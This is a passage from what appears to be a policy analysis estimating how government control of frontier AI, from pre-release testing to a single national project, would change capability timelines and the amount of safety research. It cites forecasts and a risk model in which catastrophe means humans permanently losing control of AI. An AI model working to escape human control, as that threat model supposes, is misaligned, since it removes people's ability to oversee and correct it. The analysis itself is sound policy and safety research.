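| Single national project | 6 to 10 (8) | 3 to 12 (6) | 0.60 to 1.05 (0.85) | 3 months later (8 sooner to 26 later) |

The range for testing is narrow because reviews mostly delay releases, not research. The top of the range for security rules applies if a tenth of research jobs need a clearance. If all of them do, the pace falls to about 0.84, and sealed networks could lower it a little further.

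A consortium would pool less compute than a full merger because its members would keep serving their own customers. The transition could be short if companies start work before the legal agreements are final, as OSRD's contractors did in World War II. Sharing methods might also make up for most of the progress lost to vetting.

The single project has the widest ranges because so much depends on how officials run it. The low estimate of its pace, 0.60, combines Szilard's figure for compartmentalization with the loss of every researcher who can't get a clearance. The high estimate, 1.05, is possible if researchers can talk as freely as they did at Los Alamos and the benefit of learning one another's methods outweighs the loss of colleagues. The middle value is close to the slowdown that the Bell System's breakup implies for a merger. The transition might delay progress by three months if staff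 keep working while they wait for clearances, or by a year if they first have to move to a guarded site.

None of these ranges includes a collapse in funding, which could follow if a secret project stopped selling its models.

With the middle values, if the capability is only 18 months away, it arrives about a month sooner under a consortium and at nearly the same time under a national project. If it is six years away, it arrives three months later under the consortium and nine months later under the national project. The most extreme results require every input to be at its limit, which is more likely than it sounds because a badly managed project would probably have both a long transition and a slow pace.

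For a national project and a capability three years away, varying the pace across its range shifts the arrival date by 20 months. Doing the same for the transition delay shifts it by nine months, and for the head start by less than five. For a capability 18 months away, the transition delay matters most, shifting the date by nine months compared with seven for the pace. A more exact count of chips would therefore improve the forecast least, although chips are the easiest of these factors to measure.

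### How much safety work would get done?

The amount of useful safety work done depends on safety's share of effort, the time available, and the productivity of safety researchers, meaning how much useful work a given effort yields. Productivity can change too, since it depends partly on access to models and help from outsiders.

If safety's share of effort rises from 5 to 8 per cent, it becomes 1.6 times as large. If the time available also falls by 20 per cent and safety researchers work at 70 per cent of their former productivity, the total amount of safety work is multiplied by 1.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.90, a 10 per cent fall. The project would have to give safety about 9 per cent of its effort to get as much safety work done as before. These figures assume that total effort per year stays the same.

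The table below starts from a share of 6 per cent and uses the arrival dates from the previous table. A total of 1 means the same amount of safety work as there would be without government control.

| Degree of control | Safety's share, per cent | Productivity | Total safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing or approval before release | 6 to 9 (7.5) | 0.95 to 1.05 (1.0) | 1.3 (0.95 to 1.7) |
| Security rules and staff vetting | 5 to 6 (5.5) | 0.7 to 0.95 (0.85) | 0.9 (0.6 to 1.3) |
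| State-led consortium | 5 to 12 (8) | 0.7 to 1.0 (0.85) | 1.1 (0.5 to 2.6) |
| Single national project | 3 to 20 (6) | 0.5 to 0.9 (0.7) | 0.8 (0.2 to 5) |

Testing would raise safety's share of resources and barely disrupt the people doing safety work. Security rules would divert some money to guards and vetting, and safety teams would lose some of their foreign researchers. A consortium might have a public budget for safety, which would raise the share, but some of its staff would need vetting too. In a national project, the share would depend mainly on whether Congress protects it, and productivity would probably fall as safety teams lost contact with outsiders and colleagues.

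The high ends of these ranges are unlikely because they require both a long delay and productive safety researchers. Most of the things that would slow a project, such as staff departures and compartmentalized information, would also slow its safety team.

The amount of safety work a national project would do depends most on the share of its effort given to safety. Raising that share from 3 to 20 per cent multiplies the amount by almost seven, while varying productivity across its estimated range changes it by less than a factor of two. With the other estimates at their middle values, the project would need to give safety about 8 per cent of its effort to match the safety work the companies would have done.

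### What is extra time worth?

That calculation includes only the amount of safety work, and nobody has measured how much protection the work provides. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research is.

In the model, every month of using a capable AI system adds some risk, and so does every increase in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks. Slowing down adds months at each level of capability, so it lowers total risk only if researchers learn enough in the extra time.

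Gan's example starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this progress takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, defined as people permanently losing control of AI. If a limit on capability research extends the period to 30 months and safety research achieves nothing, the chance rises by about 5 percentage points.

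If safety research works, the extra year is very valuable. Gan considers a regulator who wants to keep the risk across three companies below about 5 per cent a month and delay no capability by more than a year. Without protection, just using the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If all compute goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes about 17 months, which fits within the 30 available. But if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

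One policy that can meet them is to spend the first year entirely on safety and then follow the original development path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The policy works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, though customers get no service for 30 months.

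A national project that reduced safety researchers' productivity to 0.7, the middle value in the table, would barely pass that test. One that reduced it to 0.5 would fail under any policy. The delay while moving to a national project would also be a poor substitute for Gan's year of safety research, because people learn very little about alignment while they wait for a clearance or move house.

The timing of a delay also matters. If safety's share stays the same and development later resumes exactly where it left off, an extra month of delay helps most at the start. After month 16 of the 18, it does more harm than good, because the model already in use is dangerous and little development remains for the delay to make safer.

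Gan also assumes diminishing returns, with half the growth in safety knowledge needing no dedicated compute (it can come from watching how released models behave, for instance) and the other half rising with the square root of safety's share. Raising the share from 5 to 8 per cent multiplies learning by 1.13 rather than 1.6, and the total in the earlier example falls by 37 per cent instead of 10. To make up for its losses, the national project would have to give safety about 16 per cent of its effort rather than 8. If returns diminish this quickly, protecting safety researchers' productivity matters at least as much as raising their share.

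The numbers in Gan's example are judgements, mostly taken from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The 75 per cent is high, and Gan cites other estimates of 5 to 25 per cent. *How to pace the US frontier* also warns that a cap on assessed risk is "less robust to government malice and/or incompetence", because assessing risk is subjective. This is a serious problem for a national project, where the government would be assessing itself.

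### How many years are left?

In November 2026, several forecasters concluded that *R* may be close to one. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly everything before 2028.

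Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. If the twofold estimate is right, the head start from pooling would shrink, because the companies would make in four months the progress that used to take eight.

Under the middle values, with one year left, a national project would bring the capability forward by about a month if the head start is eight months, but delay it by three months if the head start is four months. Pooled compute could also run more AI researchers, which might restore part of the lost head start, but only if the project got the chips working together within a few months.

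Other forecasts give longer waits. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many people remain sceptical of such short timelines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found early in the year that some laboratory leaders expected AGI within one to four years and that prediction markets pointed to the 2030s. The median forecast in a large survey of experts was 2047. Forecasters disagree partly because they define AGI differently.

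The forecasts also change a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, a bigger shift than the middle estimate above for any degree of control. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened their timelines only slightly. At that point even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the speed-up they inferred from METR's estimate three months later. A forecaster who is unsure whether *R* is one or six can't be sure whether a takeover would speed AI up or slow it down.

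### How likely is a takeover?

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), shows what a government takeover might look like. In it, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026. Merging the best researchers takes about a year, and one group gets almost half of the country's AI compute. The American Defense Department moves slowly because of its procurement rules. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent.

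In the more hopeful of the two endings to *AI 2027*, the United States combines its leading projects and brings in outside researchers to help with alignment. Such a merger would make safety work more productive. If productivity rose by a fifth instead of falling by 30 per cent, the national project in the earlier table would do about 30 per cent more safety work than the companies, rather than 24 per cent less. But officials would have to give the outside researchers access that is normally denied on classified projects.

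The most careful estimate of the odds of a government-led project comes from a 2025 workshop of forecasters and policy experts, described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. On average, participants gave a 34 per cent chance that such a project will build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming an American developer builds it by 2035. A project counts as government-led only if the government decides when training starts and stops and also acquires the finished model, so testing and security rules alone don't qualify.

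The 34 per cent is made up of 14 points for a consortium, 9 for a single contractor, 4 for a government laboratory, 4 for nationalising a company and 3 for legally compelling one. Participants were very unsure, with an average 90 per cent interval of 11 to 61 per cent, and discussion hardly changed their minds. They also thought AI might advance too quickly for the government to act in time, which looks more likely if the decisive year is 2027.

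Public forecasting sites give similar odds for a looser question, whether the government will take control of any AI company or project:

- Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) showed 20 per cent for a takeover before 2029, from 82 forecasters.
- PredictMarketCap (2026) listed odds of 37 per cent in March on Kalshi, where people bet real money, for operational control before 2030.
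- Octagon AI later put the same market at 40 per cent, but traders had exchanged only 419 contracts. In April the price fell by nine points and recovered two days later for no known reason.

Weighting the middle estimates by the workshop's odds gives an average delay of about half a month for a capability three years away. This calculation counts contractors and legal compulsion as consortia, counts government laboratories and nationalisation as national projects, and assumes that nothing beyond testing happens in the remaining cases. If security rules apply in all of those cases instead, the delay is just under three months.

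That average hides the outcomes a planner would most want to know about, such as a national project that runs two years late. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would change under different policies, because a planner can learn little from an event's probability about how a particular decision would change it.
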